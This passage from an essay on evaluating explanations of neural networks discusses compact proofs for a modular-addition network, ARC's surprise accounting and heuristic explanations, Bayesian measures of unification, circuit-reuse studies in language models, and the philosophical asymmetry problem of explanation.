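A neuron replaces negative values of x with zero, which is the same as computing x/2 + |x|/2, and these limits apply only to the |x|/2 term. The x/2 term is simple enough to summarise separately. For the two terms together, the best limit is better than the trivial one for only three of the four frequencies. Yip and colleagues also leave out some smaller contributions to the scores, so they have no guarantee of the whole network's accuracy.

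The same pattern appears in many other networks, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the actual error was below 0.1 on 82 per cent of them. The typical guarantee for those circles was a little under half the trivial limit.

Gross and colleagues say that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight. Yip and colleagues can claim one, since nobody had described the layer as integration before. Their analysis also explained why these networks' scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The pizza method works badly when a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle, and most neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, that helps in exactly those cases.

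### Counting surprise

A compact proof has two scores, and nothing says how much extra work a tighter guarantee is worth. A common unit would solve this. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proposed using bits for both. He was writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that had funded the work on compact proofs. The formula is

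total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences or free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could be either value, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

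The NOT gates in the top half of the circuit are also related to those in the bottom half. Stating this takes 15 bits and saves about 15, so on its own it achieves almost nothing. But wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating that takes another 7 bits, and the two patterns together show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. Since one of the halves must output TRUE, the last gate always outputs TRUE. The total is now 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

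Surprise accounting has the form of a two-part code, but unlike the usual kind, it takes the circuit as given. The shortest two-part code for the circuit's outputs is "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and doesn't mention the gates. In surprise accounting, the aim is to explain why *this circuit* always outputs TRUE, so restating the pattern in the outputs doesn't help.

For the adding network, the starting surprise would be about 87,100 bits if every answer were equally likely, the same as the length of the table. A printout of the weights wouldn't reduce it, because one starts from the weights. The circles should reduce it a great deal, but to count the bits, one would have to decide which features of the weights are coincidences and how unlikely each one is.

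That decision is as arbitrary as the choice of code. Noticing the last OR gate counts as 1 bit only if every gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, it counts as 4 bits. The choice is obvious for a circuit that somebody deliberately built from AND and OR gates, but a trained network comes with no list of alternatives.

The method does handle memorisation sensibly. For a network that has memorised facts, ARC accepts a table of answers as a good enough explanation if nothing else has a lower total surprise. The method also suggests stopping the search once the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

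### Why ARC gives up on proof

Noticing the OR gate makes the circuit's behaviour less surprising, but it proves nothing about the circuit. ARC deliberately allows such explanations because it considers strict proof unworkable for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction that could occur between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour. In practice this means proving that structure is absent, which is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to doubt it.

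ARC instead assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and revises its estimate when someone points out more. It calls this a heuristic explanation. Errors are treated as unrelated unless someone has shown a connection, so a hundred errors of size 1 add up to about 10 instead of 100. ARC produced such an explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the proof that takes three numbers at a time, but it estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

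However, the estimate can be too high or too low. Structure that nobody has noticed could lower the network's accuracy without changing the estimate. A proof's guarantee holds even if it is weak, whereas the reliability of a heuristic explanation depends on how well people have searched for structure.

### Larger networks

Both methods need to work on much larger networks before researchers can use them to study language models. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools. Other researchers have used compact proofs on networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, but those networks are small too.

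ARC changed direction in 2025. According to Eric, in *ARC progress update*, it now aims to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does. It still measures accuracy for a given amount of work, but the baseline is sampling instead of brute force. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did better than sampling for networks made of ordinary layers with random weights.

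Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, how activations vary together, and optionally higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these takes more computation and gives a better estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently small error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a restricted kind of neuron. In experiments with ordinary neurons, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across a very wide range of compute levels, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

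This is an advance in estimation, but a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism to explain. The method provides the default guess that a heuristic explanation would have to improve on. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates for random networks.

Researchers don't yet know how to describe what a trained network has learned in a form that such an estimator can use. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Its best guess involves compression with a limit on running time. A short program containing the rules of some board games and a training method determines everything about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, but takes a long time to run. A series of longer but faster programs might reveal structure that is hard to see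 in the short one. The adding network's training script has the same drawback as the short program.

The overview also raises a more basic obstacle, which is that a short explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it if the network's weights were scrambled. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms.

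### Is a cheap check a sign of understanding?

If a guarantee is tight and takes little compute to check, that is good evidence that somebody has found real structure in the network. The check has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, so a false account of the mechanism will usually make the guarantee too weak to be useful. For example, nobody could turn the false story about carrying digits into a short proof about the adding network's weights.

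The evidence is weaker in the other direction. In wide networks with random weights, one can estimate an output with little computation even though there is no learned algorithm to understand. A network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer because its weights are zero also takes very little computation to check. And a network can take a lot of computation to check even when people understand its mechanism well, if its errors are hard to bound. The proofs for finding the largest number guarantee only 70 per cent when they take two numbers at a time, but adding that shortcut does not make researchers understand the mechanism less well.

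Measuring the computation needed to check a proof also leaves out the work of finding it. Some of the verifiers break a matrix into simpler patterns, and Gross and colleagues count only the steps needed to confirm that the pieces are correct. This is standard for proofs, which are often much easier to check than to find. But a computer could then search for years and produce a proof that takes little computation to check, yet nobody can follow.

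Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the verifier's steps. They leave out the general argument that the verifier's answer is valid, which is the part a person would read, because any reasonable argument is much shorter than the list of weights. Leaving it out is fair when comparing the computation in two proofs, and the same argument serves all 151 networks. But the argument contains the facts about averages and attention that make the shortcuts work, and a reader who only watched the verifier run would see two million arithmetic steps and a percentage without learning those facts.

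## Can one score how well an explanation unifies?

Description length measures how short an explanation is, and proof length measures how little computation it takes to check. Neither directly measures how well an explanation connects many facts, which is what Friedman and Kitcher wanted. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) includes a formula for measuring this. Its framework lists unification as one of 14 explanatory virtues, defined as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

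They draw these virtues from four traditions. Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness (success with new observations) come from Thomas Kuhn. The requirements that an explanation be falsifiable and hard to vary come from Karl Popper and David Deutsch, and the appeal to general laws comes from Hempel's model. The fourth tradition is Bayesian statistics, and they take their formula for unification from a Bayesian paper about human reasoning, *From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020).

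### One probability in several parts

In experiments, people judge explanations by many standards, but Bayesian theories of reasoning allow only one, the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that the many standards are parts of that one probability. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, together called x, Bayes' rule gives

log P(E|x) = log P(x|E) + log P(E) + a constant

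P(E) is the prior, the probability of E before anyone looks at the observations, and simplicity belongs there. P(x|E) is the probability that E gives to the observations. Splitting up its logarithm produces most of the Bayesian virtues:

- accuracy, P(x|E), is the probability that E gives to all the observations together;
- descriptiveness, Σ log P(xᵢ|E), is how well E predicts each observation on its own;
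- co-explanation, log [P(x|E) / ∏ P(xᵢ|E)], is how much better E predicts the observations together than one at a time;
- power is the average descriptiveness one would expect if E were true, so it is high when E makes definite predictions about single observations;
- unification is the average co-explanation one would expect if E were true, so it is high when, according to E, the observations depend strongly on one another.

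Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to log accuracy. Power and unification add up to another virtue, precision, which is the log accuracy one would expect if E were true.

Suppose two coins lie under two cups, and E is the claim that somebody placed them the same way up, with heads and tails equally likely. Both turn out to be heads. Under E, each coin has a probability of 1/2 of being heads, and the probability that both are heads is also 1/2. If the coins were independent, it would be 1/4. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so E has a co-explanation of 1 bit. Co-explanation without the logarithm and the condition on E is the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence.

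Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision in the same words as Wojtowicz and DeDeo, but the formula Ayonrinde and Jaburi give averages over "possible" observations without saying how likely each one is. For a network that adds without errors, counting every conceivable table of answers equally would give the correct rule a precision of minus infinity, because the rule gives zero probability to every table but one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo average over what would happen if the rule were true, which gives 0, the best possible value, so their version is the one to use.

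An explanation can unify in this sense without being simple. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that conspiracy theories are highly unified because they connect everything through hidden plots, but they need an elaborate set of hidden causes. In Kitcher's theory, by contrast, an explanation that needs many patterns unifies less.

### The rule and the table both score zero

If the adding network makes no errors, the rule (a + b) mod 113 gives each of its 12,769 answers a probability of 1. Their joint probability and the product of their separate probabilities are then both 1, so co-explanation is log(1/1) = 0. Unification is also 0, since the rule leaves nothing to average over.

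The table of answers and the printout of the weights also give each answer a probability of 1, so they score 0 on both measures.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo mention this special case in a footnote. If an explanation leaves no room for variation, they say, knowing one fact can't help to predict another, because nothing is left to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the complete record of a network's computation lacks co-explanation and unification, but because it treats all inputs independently. The formula doesn't support that reason, because it also gives a score of 0 to the rule, which treats all inputs alike.

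The difficulty also arises without certainty, because all of these quantities depend only on the probabilities that an explanation assigns. Two explanations with the same predictions therefore get the same scores, however differently they are built. Adding activations and ablation results to the observations would separate the circles from the bare rule, which predicts nothing about the network's internals. But the printout predicts every activation and ablation result with certainty, so it would score at least as well as the circles.

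The preference for the rule over the table therefore has to come from the prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description length, the rule starts with an advantage of about 87,000 bits, the difference between the two lengths. Wojtowicz and DeDeo don't commit to this prior, and say that the right measure of simplicity will generally depend on context.

New observations can help distinguish the rule from a table if the table is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's fruitfulness as the probability it gives to observations nobody had when it was written. A table of the 3,830 training pairs doesn't cover the other 8,939, whereas the rule covers every pair. But a complete table is exactly as fruitful as the rule.

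### Uncertain predictions

Uncertainty about individual answers doesn't change the result. If an explanation gives each answer a probability of 99 per cent and treats the errors as independent, the joint probability of the answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so co-explanation is still 0. The score can be positive only if the answers share some uncertainty.

Suppose someone trained the network to compute (a + b + s) mod 113 and forgot to write down s. A colleague who knows the formula but not s has to give each of the 113 possible answers a probability of 1/113 on any one input. But she could work out s from a single answer, and then every other answer from s. She therefore gives the full set of answers a probability of 1/113 too, and her explanation has a co-explanation of 12,768 × 6.82, or about 87,080 bits.

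She then runs the network once and finds that s is 0, so her explanation is now the ordinary rule. Her log accuracy for the full set has risen from −6.82 bits to 0, which makes this a better explanation, but its co-explanation has fallen to 0.

The Bayesian sum is sound, because her descriptiveness rose by slightly more than her co-explanation fell. Treating co-explanation as something to maximise would be a mistake, because at a given accuracy an explanation loses one bit of descriptiveness for every bit of co-explanation it gains.

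The split between co-explanation and descriptiveness also depends on how one records the observations. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's example, if doctors recorded a patient's temperature minus blood oxygenation instead of recording the two separately, the same diagnosis would be less co-explanatory and more descriptive, though the total would stay the same. Similarly, the colleague could write down the first answer and then how far each later answer is from the first. She can predict all those differences without knowing s, so her co-explanation would be 0 from the start. Medicine has standard measurements, but researchers can describe a neural network in neurons, features or circles, and each choice may give a different unification score.

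### Hard to vary

Deutsch's example of an explanation that is easy to vary is the Greek myth about winter. Persephone has to visit Hades once a year, and her mother Demeter makes the world cold out of grief. One could swap the characters and still predict one winter a year. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis is hard to vary, because changing its details changes the predictions.

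Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a score,

hv(E) = log P(x|E) − k(E)

where k is some measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if the score is at a local maximum, meaning that no small edit to the explanation would raise it.

With both terms in bits, this is a two-part code length with a minus sign in front:

−hv(E) = k(E) + (−log₂ P(x|E)) = bits for the explanation + bits for what it leaves over

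Maximising the score is therefore the same as following the MDL principle. It is also the same as maximising the Bayesian probability of E, if the prior halves with each bit of complexity. The rule for the adding network scores −72 as program text, and the table scores about −87,100. The score correctly ranks the rule above the table, but only because the rule is shorter.

Requiring a local maximum helps less. Deleting one answer from the table saves 6.82 bits, but the reader then has to guess among 113 candidates, which reduces accuracy by the same amount. Changing an answer gives zero probability to what the network does. No edit to a single entry improves the table, so the table is hard to vary by this test. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither term much, so the myth fails the test only if a tie counts as failing.

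The choice of k matters as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest Kolmogorov complexity as one possibility, but the shortest program that prints the table runs the rule in a loop. By that measure, the table is almost as simple as the rule and scores almost as well. To prefer the rule, one has to measure the length of the explanation as written.

### Ratings by rubric

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their framework to four methods, using a three-level rubric rather than computing any of the formulas. The rubric rates how much weight each method gives a virtue, not how well any particular explanation exhibits it. For unification, the top level goes to methods that measure how well a single account covers diverse observations, and the bottom level to methods that give this no weight.

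They rate clustering, which groups inputs or activations and uses a typical member to represent each group, as falsifiable but not causal. They rate sparse autoencoders higher, especially MDL-SAEs, whose measure of simplicity they prefer to sparsity. Sparse autoencoders also provide some co-explanation, in their view, because one dictionary has to represent all the activations in a layer. But some features barely affect the network's output, so researchers can vary them freely. Circuits rate well on causal explanation but poorly on co-explanation, because most researchers study one circuit at a time and give no extra credit when two circuits share parts. All three methods rate poorly on unification and on the use of general laws. Compact proofs, which directly reward accuracy and simplicity, rate best overall.

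These ratings are two people's judgements about the habits of a field, and calculation can't settle a disagreement about them. Researchers can, however, measure whether different tasks use the same parts of a network, which is relevant to the rating of circuits.

### Do different tasks use the same parts?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before and copying what came next. Models use them for many tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this kind of reuse in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the circuits for two tasks. One was to work out which of two named people receives something the other gives away, and the other was to give the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared 78 per cent of their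 attention heads.

The shared heads might be ones that the model needs for everything, so we can't conclude from them that one mechanism explains both tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this possibility in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they found the most important tenth of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in this top tenth for at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples of every task.

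They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) as the parts, and once with single neurons. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The first row of the table gives the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The second row gives the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when its own circuit is removed rather than another task's.

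| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between examples of one task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from removing a task's own circuit | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large parts are stable across examples but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

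In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These parts look more like general machinery than a common algorithm for addition and science questions. Addition was a partial exception to the pattern. Removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

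The result also depends on the method. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either), while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a reason for caution in taking shared parts as evidence of unification.

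In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared connections instead of parts. They studied five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that require facts or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. For each task in each of five models, they looked for the smallest EAP-IG circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11, which is low but well above chance. Two random circuits that each had 2 per cent of the connections, a typical size here, would have an overlap of about 0.01. Pairs of language-form tasks overlapped slightly more, at 0.15.

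Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Some tasks concern language form and others require facts or reasoning, and circuits did better on other tasks from their own group than on tasks from the other group. The tasks within a group therefore seem to have more in common than their shared connections suggest. This is better evidence of unification than counting shared connections, because it tests whether what explains one task also works for another.

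A part that two tasks share may do different things in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C were present, and asked about one of them. They edited an early activation in two models to make them answer about the second fact while the written instruction still asked about the first. After the edit, the same attention heads responded to different facts.

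For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett also described how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one, before and after the edit. They used these descriptions to predict the later head's response to a separate change. The description that matched the condition gave 53.6 per cent less squared error than the average of the two descriptions in Gemma-2-9B, but only 5.0 per cent less in Qwen3-14B. This is close to a direct test of whether one description can cover two tasks. Using a single description makes predictions much less accurate in Gemma and slightly less accurate in Qwen, although the average isn't necessarily the best single description.

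*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes a Primitive Reuse Index that takes such differences into account. An operation found in one family of tasks counts as reused only if it reappears in the same role in an unrelated family. The paper calls this a question of transfer rather than compression, but the two are hard to separate, because an operation that keeps its role needs only one description for both tasks, which saves bits, while an operation that changes role needs a separate description for each.

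The evidence of a shared role is stronger when the task stays the same and only its presentation changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompt for the same tasks. On average, 73 per cent of the attention heads it identified as representing a task were the same for both styles, and they produced the same outputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looked for the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The three sets overlapped most when they contained only the few most important neurons, and the overlap fell as they grew to include less important ones.

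*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) then tested whether such a core helps predict the model's answers. It found the circuit for sums written in digits and measured how strongly the model used that circuit on each problem written in words. In every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers, the model used the circuit more on the problems it got right. When it hardly used the circuit, it got almost none right. This is a correlation, and strong use of the circuit didn't guarantee a correct answer. But it links successes in several formats to one part of the network, and it would not have appeared if the shared circuit had nothing to do with solving the problems in words.

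## Can a global measure tell an explanation from what it explains?

The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of the flagpole's shadow. The same geometry gives the height from the length of the shadow, and that calculation is just as short. But the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall, because the builders determined its height. Philosophers call this the asymmetry problem, because A may explain B without B explaining A, even when we can derive each from the other. The flagpole is a standard objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's model, in which both derivations count as explanations.

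The same problem arises with the network that adds modulo 113. Given 100 and 50, it outputs 37. Anyone who knows the output and the second input can work out the first input by subtracting modulo 113. This works for all 12,769 pairs of inputs and is as easy as adding. But the output doesn't explain the first input, which somebody typed in before the network computed anything.

A global measure, such as coherence or total description length, scores a whole set of statements or data without regard to which part explains which. If the score is the same whether the flagpole explains the shadow or the shadow explains the flagpole, a good score isn't enough to show that something is an explanation.

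### Friedrich the philosopher

Understanding seems to have a lot to do with how well a person's beliefs hang together. The philosopher Peter Kosso imagined an "Omniscienter", who knows every particular fact about the universe but sees no connections between them, and so understands nothing. Gijsbers (2015), in *Can Probabilistic Coherence be a Measure of Understanding?*, tested whether existing measures of coherence could also measure understanding. He used two of them:

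Shogenji's coherence = P(all the statements are true) / product of their separate probabilities

Olsson's coherence = P(all the statements are true) / P(at least one is true)

Shogenji's measure is 1 when the statements are independent and higher when they support one another. Olsson's runs from 0 to 1.

The example has three statements: studying philosophy makes people wise, Friedrich studied philosophy, and Friedrich is wise. Suppose that the first is certain, that 2 per cent of people have studied philosophy, and that 10 per cent are wise. Somebody who believes all three statements understands why Friedrich is wise, but not why he studied philosophy.

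| Statements, in addition to the law about philosophy | Shogenji | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| He studied philosophy | 1 | 0.02 |
| He is wise | 1 | 0.1 |
| He studied philosophy and is wise | 10 | 0.02 |
| He studied philosophy and is not wise | 0 | 0 |
| He is wise and did not study philosophy | 0.82 | 0.08 |

By one possible test, a person understands a fact if adding it to her other beliefs makes them more coherent. By Shogenji's measure, adding Friedrich's wisdom last raises coherence from 1 to 10, which is the right result. But adding his studies last also raises it from 1 to 10, because the formula contains only a joint probability and a product, neither of which depends on the order of the statements.

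A second test compares adding the fact with adding its opposite. Shogenji's measure fails this test too, since 10 is higher than both 0.82 and 0. The result for Friedrich's wisdom is the same if the law is only 90 per cent certain.

Olsson's measure can never rise when somebody adds a statement, so by the first test nobody understands anything. On the second test it gives the right result for both facts, but Gijsbers shows that this is only because wise people who never studied philosophy (8 per cent) outnumber philosophers (2 per cent). If only 3 per cent of people were wise, the scores would be 0.02 with his studies and 0.01 without them, and the test would wrongly imply that we understand why he studied philosophy.

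Other formulas built from probabilities have the same problem. Suppose two properties always occur together, such as being a moving charged object and being an object that can be deflected by a magnetic field. The two facts about an object then have the same probabilistic relations to everything else, so no such formula can distinguish them. But the object's charge and motion explain why a magnetic field can deflect it, and not the other way around.

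One could reply that understanding is less one-sided than explanation, and that learning an effect may help a person understand its cause a little. Gijsbers accepts this possibility. His argument requires only that the person understands one of the two facts better than the other.

Co-explanation is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, with the probabilities taken from an explanation, so it doesn't depend on the order of the observations either. Suppose the explanation is the rule (a + b) mod 113, all inputs are equally likely, and the inputs count as observations too. Any two of "the first input is 100", "the second input is 50" and "the answer is 37" are independent, so Shogenji's measure for them is 1. Adding the third raises the measure to 113 and co-explanation from 0 to 6.82 bits, whichever one we add last.

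### What a coherence measure would need

Gijsbers identifies four things a coherence theory would have to add, the first of which is a ranking of statements. Laws and other connecting principles rank highest because they help us understand particular facts, which in turn help us understand accidental patterns. For example, everyone in a room might have a beard because Victor, John and Hassan are the only people there and each has one, but the pattern does little to explain Victor's beard. Before calculating coherence for a fact, one would therefore have to remove everything ranked below it.

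The second is a way to remove duplicates. "John is a male human" fits perfectly with "John is human", but only because it repeats that John is human.

Duplicates also make it hard to find which beliefs are responsible for a rise in coherence. In one of his examples, somebody believes a law that everything with property F also has property G, that a has F, that b has F, that a has G, and the combined statement that a has F and b has G. Adding "b has G" doubles the coherence from 8 to 16. The law and the belief that b has F explain why b has G. But if we remove any one of the five beliefs, adding "b has G" still doubles the coherence. The effect disappears only if we remove two, such as the law and the combined statement. So this test gives the combined statement, which explains nothing, as large a role as the law.

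The third requirement is that understanding should depend on which principles a person believes and on whether those principles really connect the facts. If the probabilities are objective, "b has F" and "b has G" have a coherence of 1.5 in this example even for someone who has never heard of the law, because the law has a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the probabilities are only the person's degrees of belief, she can get the same score from an irrelevant principle by assigning it the same probabilities.

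The fourth, unlike the first three, is a way to account for the direction of causation. Friedrich's studies and his wisdom are both particular facts, so they have the same rank, and neither repeats the other.

Gijsbers also finds that coherence has four advantages over the theory of Schurz and Lambert, in which beliefs are either basic or derived from basic ones. Coherence can cover understanding that doesn't take the form of an argument. It can increase when a fact gets a second explanation, whereas in Schurz and Lambert's theory a second explanation adds nothing if the fact is already fully derived. It allows some understanding of the most basic laws, through how they fit together. And it gives a precise number, while Schurz and Lambert offer only a partial ranking.

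The second advantage matters for interpretability, because a researcher who knows how the adding network computes its answers understands more if they also know how training produced it. The precise number is less useful, since it is 10 for both facts about Friedrich. Gijsbers doubts that the two theories can be combined, because one relies on a relation with a direction and the other on a relation without one, but he doesn't prove that they can't be. He suggests keeping both, as accounts of different parts of what people mean by understanding.

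### Counting bits in either order

Description length has the same problem as coherence. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, the number of bits needed to describe two objects together doesn't depend on which comes first:

K(x) + K(y|x*) = K(y) + K(x|y*), up to a constant

Here x* is the shortest program that prints x. If we supply x and y instead of their shortest programs, the two sides can differ by more, but only by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the complexities. It follows that x contains as much information about y as y does about x. In Shannon's theory, which deals with averages over random sources, the corresponding result follows from the definitions. The result for individual objects is much harder to prove, and Péter Gács proved it in 1974.

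Let x be the rule (a + b) mod 113 and y the table of the adding network's answers. We can describe both by starting with the rule, which takes 72 bits of program text, and adding an instruction to run it on every pair of inputs. We can also start with the table. The shortest program we know for printing it also runs the rule on every pair, and takes fewer than 500 bits. A short program can then recover the rule from the table by trying formulas in order of length until one fits. Both totals are a few hundred bits, and changing the programming language could change which is smaller.

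The table takes up 87,100 bits only if someone writes out every answer. The large gap between that figure and the length of the rule shows that writing the answers out this way is wasteful, but not that the rule produced them.

The same is true of flagpoles. Suppose we measure the heights and shadows of a hundred flagpoles at the same moment on level ground. We can write down the heights and one ratio and calculate the shadows, or write down the shadows and the ratio and calculate the heights. The two records are about equally long.

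A two-part code puts the model first and the data second, but the person using it decides what counts as data before counting any bits. She then uses the MDL principle to compare models of those data, and the total length can't show whether she has the model and the data the right way round.

### Explaining a thing by itself

The extreme case is a fact used as its own explanation. If we believe that the network answered 37 and add the same statement again, Shogenji's coherence rises from 1 to 113, exactly as much as when we added the answer to the two inputs. Measured in bits, no object contains more information about y than y itself.

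Gijsbers argues that every proposition explains itself in Kitcher's theory, because Kitcher's rule against spurious patterns still allows some patterns that derive each conclusion from itself.

Kitcher's rule also makes it hard to give logic a place in the theory. If we can explain p and q separately, we should be able to explain "p and q". Kitcher could add every valid form of inference as a separate pattern, but there are infinitely many, so nothing would be unified. He could use a single pattern that covers all valid inferences, but his rule would exclude it. Or he could not count logical inferences as patterns, but then the best set of inferences would contain only logical ones, including the inference from each fact to itself.

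A version of self-explanation also arises in interpretability. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) proposes studying language models by looking for regularities in their outputs. It defines a "behaviour" as a function that takes the model's input and predicts some feature of its output, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. It measures how well a behaviour explains the model by the mutual information between the behaviour and the model's output.

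If the model doesn't use randomness, the behaviour with the most information is the model itself. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate, because it explains a great deal by their measure but brings nobody closer to explaining the model. Their remedy is to choose the behaviour that minimises

length of the behaviour's description + α × uncertainty about the output that remains

where α sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts. For the adding network, the rule costs 72 bits and leaves no uncertainty. With no rule at all, each answer has an uncertainty of 6.82 bits. The rule is therefore worth stating if α is above about 10.6. A copy of the network predicts the answers just as well but costs over seven million bits, so it always loses to the rule.

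This remedy removes the copy, but the direction still comes from the definition, which requires a behaviour to predict the model's output from its input. If we swapped the roles and predicted the first input from the answer and the second input, subtraction would score as well as addition does now.

### Comparing patterns and assigning roles

Kitcher thought that unification itself could show why the flagpole explains its shadow. According to Gijsbers, Kitcher's argument starts from a very general pattern, which derives any object's size from how it originated and what has happened to it since. A pattern that derives size from shadows would add nothing to this one, and it couldn't replace it, because some objects are in the dark, some are transparent and some give off light.

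One could still derive the height of an unlit tower from the shadow it *would* cast if it were lit. But transparent objects would need a different pattern, perhaps one that imagines them painted, and lamps would need another. Kitcher concludes that a science based on shadows needs many patterns to do what ours does with one.

Gijsbers objects that scientists may know the length of a flagpole's shadow but nothing about the flagpole's history, in which case the shadow pattern does yield something new. To avoid this, Kitcher would have to assume that scientists have complete information, the kind of idealisation he wanted to avoid. Gijsbers also objects that statements about the shadow an object would cast are close to causal statements, which Kitcher was trying to derive.

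In the most serious objection, Gijsbers proposes a pattern that explains causes by their effects. It derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through. Gijsbers notes that Eric Barnes pursued a similar idea in 1992. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so with complete information this pattern covers as much as Kitcher's.

Kitcher's comparison therefore works only if derivations from causes cover more cases than derivations from effects. They do in some networks, such as the one that finds the largest of four numbers. Its inputs determine the answer, but if the answer is 50 and three of the inputs are 50, 12 and 31, the fourth could be anything from 0 to 50. Deriving inputs from answers therefore covers fewer cases, and Kitcher's comparison gives the right result. For the adding network, subtraction covers as many cases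 as addition, so the comparison gives no result.

Schurz and Lambert add principles about causes to the body of knowledge rather than trying to derive the direction of explanation. Arguments from causes to effects then count for more than arguments from effects to causes, which meets the fourth requirement for a coherence theory. Gijsbers finds that their theory meets the other three because it removes duplicates, separates data from hypotheses and requires correct arguments from things the person believes. But Schurz and Lambert give up Kitcher's ambition to obtain causes from unification.

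That loss matters less for interpretability than for most sciences. Astronomers have to discover what causes what, but anyone who builds a network knows the order in which it computes its layers. When the network processes an input, an earlier activation can affect a later one, but not the reverse. However, this order only shows which activations could affect others, not which ones do, and it doesn't put two features in the same layer in order.

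### Looking for a direction in the data

Separating what is regular in the data from what is accidental might reveal the direction of explanation without any knowledge of causes. Kolmogorov's structure function makes this separation using sets. For each limit on program length, in bits, it finds the smallest set that contains the data and that a program within the limit can list. A description of the data then has two parts, the program for the set and the position of the data in the set. The set is optimal if the two parts together are as short as the shortest description of the data.

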